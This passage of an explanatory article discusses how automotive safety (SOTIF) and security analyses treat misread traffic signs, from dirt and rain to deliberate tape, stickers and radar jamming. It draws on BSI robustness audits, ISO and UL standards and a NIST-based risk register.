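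The projected sign is an example from *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a web page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The agency suggests that the car use context to reject such signs. This would also help with the lorry's sticker.

The Mitsubishi engineers then simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at 25 km/h while a transmitter jammed its radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late to avoid a crash. When it combined the radar with a camera, it stopped in time. The engineers also compared two rules for confirming an object. Requiring two detections in two attempts led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring nine in 12, but sometimes made the car brake too soon.

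Designing a sign detector involves a similar choice. Suppose the detector reports a non-existent sign in 5% of frames, a sticker hides a real sign in half of them, and the frames are independent. Over 12 frames, requiring two detections in a row accepts the false sign 2.6% of the time and finds the real sign 91% of the time. Requiring nine detections in 12 frames practically never accepts the false sign, but finds the real one only 7% of the time. A SOTIF team worried about needless braking would choose the stricter rule and might not notice that it makes real signs easier for an attacker to hide.

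The published tests don't show how well the framework works for signs. All three worked evaluations use radar jamming, although the list of attacks includes printed patches that disturb a camera. The list contains only published attacks. None of the 102 scenarios has an assigned likelihood, so the simulations can identify attacks that the car survives but can't show how much the others add to the residual risk.

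Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, propose using attacks to improve the ordinary SOTIF tests. They are especially interested in universal perturbations, single patterns that make a network err on many different images. Developers could use these patterns to imitate bad weather and sensor failures, then retrain the network on the cases it gets wrong.

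This could help a team that has few photographs of rare conditions. But a pattern computed to fool a network differs from rain, and Yan and Yin report no experiment showing that a classifier hardened against such patterns reads wet signs better. The team also can't include failures on computed patterns in an hourly rate, because their frequency on the road is unknown.

They also suggest certified randomised smoothing, which provides a mathematical guarantee. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. That label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

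R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, R is about 0.58. Tape that turns a single pixel of a greyscale image from white to black makes a change of size 1, which is outside the guarantee. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee but make the digits harder to read. The method also guarantees only that the label won't change, so if the classifier misreads the dirty 60 sign as 80, the guarantee could apply to that wrong label.

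### Safety and threat analyses side by side

Pavlitska and colleagues analyse natural and deliberate misreading separately, but start both analyses from the same description of the item and the same five weaknesses of its neural network: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that people can't explain, implausible outputs, and lack of robustness to small changes in the input.

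For each weakness, the analysts consider how it could make something go wrong by accident and how an attacker could exploit it. For instance, a car that generalises poorly might overlook an unfamiliar object, and an attacker might put such an object in its path. They then derive safety goals from the hazards and security goals from the threats, and compare the two.

In the roadworks case, the shared weakness would be that the classifier misreads partly closed digits. Dirt would appear in the safety analysis and tape in the threat analysis, and the teams would see that the two share remedies. The comparison can also show that the same error has a different priority in each analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues judge implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, to have a fairly low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can provoke them on purpose.

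Their choice of safety analysis suits misread signs poorly. They pair the TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262 because the main automotive standards require both methods and define their steps. But HARA was designed for malfunctions, and developers can't use the resulting ASIL to determine how many dirty signs to test or how many misreadings to accept. An analysis under ISO 21448, with triggering conditions and an acceptance criterion, could replace HARA in the workflow.

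Pavlitska and colleagues also write that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. That may be literally true, but it is misleading because the standard does address machine learning. A table in the same paper describes the standard as covering insufficiencies of machine learning. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO says that the document builds on concepts in Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, which deals with machine learning. ISO 21448 also includes algorithmic misclassification in its example of a car that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

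The workflow ends with an ASIL for the hazard and a risk level for the threat but has no rule for combining them, so a manufacturer that can afford only one improvement still has to compare the two by judgment. The five weaknesses are also very broad. "Lack of robustness" covers both a sticker on a vehicle and poisoned training data, whose remedies have little in common.

### One error limit for rain and attacks

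The German security agency has taken a more direct approach by testing natural and deliberate changes with the same measure. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to recognise 43 types of German sign. The networks classified 99.0% and 97.4% of unaltered test images correctly. The researchers then searched for changes to each image that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They counted an image as robust only if the network answered correctly for every variation they tried, so the score measures the worst case within a chosen range.

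Both networks scored at least 93.9% for noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. When the researchers let every pixel change slightly and independently, only about half the images remained robust for the less accurate network and virtually none for the more accurate one. Both networks also did very badly when the search could place one ordinary sticker anywhere on the sign. Accuracy on clean pictures therefore did not reliably indicate how the networks would handle an altered sign.

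Images were less robust to combined changes than to single ones. In one test, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting the sign within the picture and 93.0% to changing its size, but only 85.5% were robust to both together. If the two weaknesses had been independent, about 88% would have been robust to both. This is some evidence for testing tape and low sun together, even if different teams are responsible for them.

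The agency then worked with the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik on requirements that an auditor could apply. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes the requirement that matters most here, which is that performance must stay within an "allowed worst-case error". Weather, lighting or an attack can cause the worst case.

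The audit tested ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, trained on unaltered pictures of German signs. To pass, the network had to classify more than 90% of the test images correctly. With simulated heavy rain added to 2,580 images, it classified about 79% correctly. The audit was repeated with projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the network's error while limiting how far each pixel can change. Accuracy fell to about 21%, so the network failed both tests.

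The network met the other two requirements tested. The training and test images were properly separate, and heat maps of 60 images per sign type showed that the network relied mainly on the centre of the picture. The heat maps give little assurance in the roadworks case, because a network can rely on the right digit and still mistake a 6 for an 8.

Alagarswamy and colleagues present the 90% threshold as an example that experts would have to justify for a real car. That threshold would be far too lenient for automatic speed control. If heavy rain affects 1% of signs and the classifier misreads a tenth of those, rain alone causes one misreading in 1,000 signs. That is ten times the illustrative limit used earlier, which was one in 10,000 for signs that would be hazardous to misread, although some of the errors would be harmless.

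The attack score is harder to interpret because it depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Almost any classifier passes if the permitted change is small enough, but an attacker with no limit can turn the 60 into a perfect 80, and no classifier could then recover the original number from the image. The attack also changes many pixels by a limited amount, whereas tape changes a few completely, so a classifier could pass one test and fail the other. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are a larger threat than digital ones and more important to test against.

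An audit's results also depend on which network it tests. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* that the sign classifiers researchers usually attack are significantly more vulnerable than general-purpose networks. An audit of single images also can't capture later steps in a commercial car, such as the sign memory described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

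The partners intended the audit as a first step. Hammerschmidt's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* reports that when they launched the preparatory project, they hoped to produce a modular guideline that the United Nations could use for vehicle rules. BSI published the full results in *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). B2B Cyber Security reported that a second project was due to develop concrete test criteria by September 2024. BSI (2023) set out a plan in conference slides for guidelines covering several industries.

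In January 2025, the agency submitted a technical guideline to the UN working party on automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Federal Office for Information Security* lists it as "Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive". The title mentions only security, so the guideline may have dropped the single limit for rain and attacks. The partners do not appear to have published an audit of a production car.

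### Broader standards and a shared risk register

ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 21448 to AI, might help combine the two analyses. According to a 2026 risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues, it addresses lack of robustness directly and recommends robustness tests, redundancy and more varied training data. A robustness test with partly closed digits would cover both dirt and tape. However, its table of contents lists no clause on attacks or vandalism, and ISO leaves hazard analysis to other standards, including ISO 21448. A manufacturer that reads the exclusion of "cybersecurity threats" strictly could therefore omit tape from its analysis.

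ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and validation of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. The 2020 technical report that preceded it had "safety and cybersecurity" in its title. The new title mentions only safety, though this doesn't prove that the content on attacks is weaker. The specification is meant for automated driving, so it would not help with a Level 1 car that only adjusts its speed.

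UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, goes further. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A manufacturer following it would have to consider the designed sticker in its safety argument. A claim that the car reads signs safely would also be hard to justify without considering ordinary graffiti, even though graffiti is not an adversarial attack. Like ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 is aimed at automated vehicles, so it does not cover the Level 1 car either.

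*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) is the most literal attempt to list natural and deliberate causes of misreading together. It applies the general AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to traffic signs. NIST hosts the profile on its website, but it grew out of a thesis and carries the version number 0.0, so it is not official guidance. It puts 23 risks in one register, from malware to a fallen sign, and scores each by adding a likelihood from 1 to 3 to an impact from 1 to 3.

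| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree or other object hides the sign | 3 | 3 | 6, critical |
| The sign has fallen | 2 | 3 | 5, high |
| The car fails to recognise a sign held by a construction worker | 2 | 3 | 5, high |
| Somebody or something has damaged or altered the sign | 1 | 3 | 4, moderate |

A single register makes shared remedies easy to spot. For the hidden sign, Carlton and Eshete recommend checking the camera against stored map data, which would also protect the car from tape on a permanent sign. But they give worked responses only for scores of 5 and 6, so they offer none for the altered sign, although they mark it as a risk to reduce.

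Vandalism also appears in the register twice. The first entry includes it among the natural changes that can confuse a classifier, with no adversary listed and a recommendation to watch the risk. The second entry, on damaged or altered signs, lists "Sign Vandals" as the adversaries. It covers both weather damage and attacks meant to deceive the car but rates their likelihood together as "unlikely", so a reader can't tell whether this means that few signs are damaged or that few people would attack one.

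### Reasons to keep the analyses separate

Analysing natural and deliberate misreading requires different skills. Hammerschmidt quotes Georg Schneider, who led the preparatory project at ZF, as saying that good protection requires knowing exactly how attackers proceed. Attack methods keep changing, and an engineer who understands fog and camera exposure may know little about them. Carlton and Eshete distinguish testing experts from cybersecurity evaluators, but they expect both to contribute to the same register. The difference in skills is a good reason to have two teams, but they can still share one list of causes.

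Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Many people need to see SOTIF evidence, including suppliers, test engineers and approval authorities. If a test finds a printed pattern that reliably makes a car read 60 as 80, every copy of the report could help an attacker until the manufacturer has updated its cars. Carlton and Eshete ask organisations to check whether each document has the right security classification. Yet 64.2% of the people they surveyed wanted to understand all the AI risks of sign recognition. A manufacturer could disclose that a weakness exists and how it affects the car's speed while keeping the pattern secret, although with tape on a digit there is hardly anything to keep secret.

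Lawyers may also prefer to keep the two analyses separate. A safety file that lists tape as a foreseeable triggering condition could help an injured worker show that the manufacturer knew of the danger. If the file lists tape only as a crime by a third party, the manufacturer may find it easier to blame the vandal. How much this matters would depend on the country and the court. Legal exposure is a weak reason to omit the tape, since researchers have already published such attacks and UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to consider relevant threats beyond those it lists.

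The best argument for separation concerns residual risk. If a joint analysis includes attackers in the same sum as dirt, the total rate of speeding becomes

R = R₀ + a × n

where R₀ is the rate from natural causes, a is the rate at which people manipulate signs, and n is the number of cars that speed at each manipulated sign. In the earlier fleet example, a single taped sign used up about 100 days' worth of the limit, and no road test can show that attackers will strike less often than that. If a has no upper limit, neither does R, and the argument for release fails however well the car reads signs.

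Berghoff and colleagues expect targeted attacks to be much harder to remedy than natural failures. They also note that not all attacks are realistic, because the effort required varies greatly and attackers differ in motive and ability. An acceptance criterion that covered every conceivable attacker would therefore keep good cars off the road without helping developers identify what to fix.

A joint analysis can avoid this by leaving *a* out of the sum and making a conditional claim. The manufacturer might claim that the car won't accelerate past roadworks if dirt or tape covers no more than a tenth of a digit. Engineers can test this claim without knowing who covered the digit or how often it happens. The SOTIF team would supply rates for dirt and ordinary vandalism, and the security team would judge whether an attacker could easily exceed the stated limit.

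The unexplained black mark from the road test would then concern both teams. The SOTIF team would count the speeding as an error unless it could show that the mark was deliberate and belonged in the security analysis. The security team would look for similar marks elsewhere. The manufacturer could no longer save 174,000 hours of driving by assuming that the mark was tape.
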